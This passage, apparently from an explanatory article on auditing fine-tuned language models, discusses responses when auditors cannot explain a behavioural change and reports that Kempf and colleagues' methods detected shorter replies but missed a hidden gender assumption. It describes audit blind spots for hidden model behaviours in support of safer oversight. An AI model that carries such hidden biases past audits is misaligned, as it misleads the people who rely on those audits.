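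If auditors still can't describe the difference, what to do next depends on where it occurs. A company might release an assistant with an unexplained change in its answers about recipes, but have experts read a few hundred replies if the change affects answers about medicine. The company could also return to an earlier version of the fine-tuned model, or repeat the training without part of the data to see whether the difference disappears.

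A confirmed description can also give false reassurance. Both of Kempf and colleagues' methods correctly identified the shorter replies but missed the hidden assumption about gender, and the AUC gap would probably have missed it too. Kempf and colleagues conclude that such methods can complement other evaluations but have not been tested thoroughly enough for a safety audit to rely on them alone.
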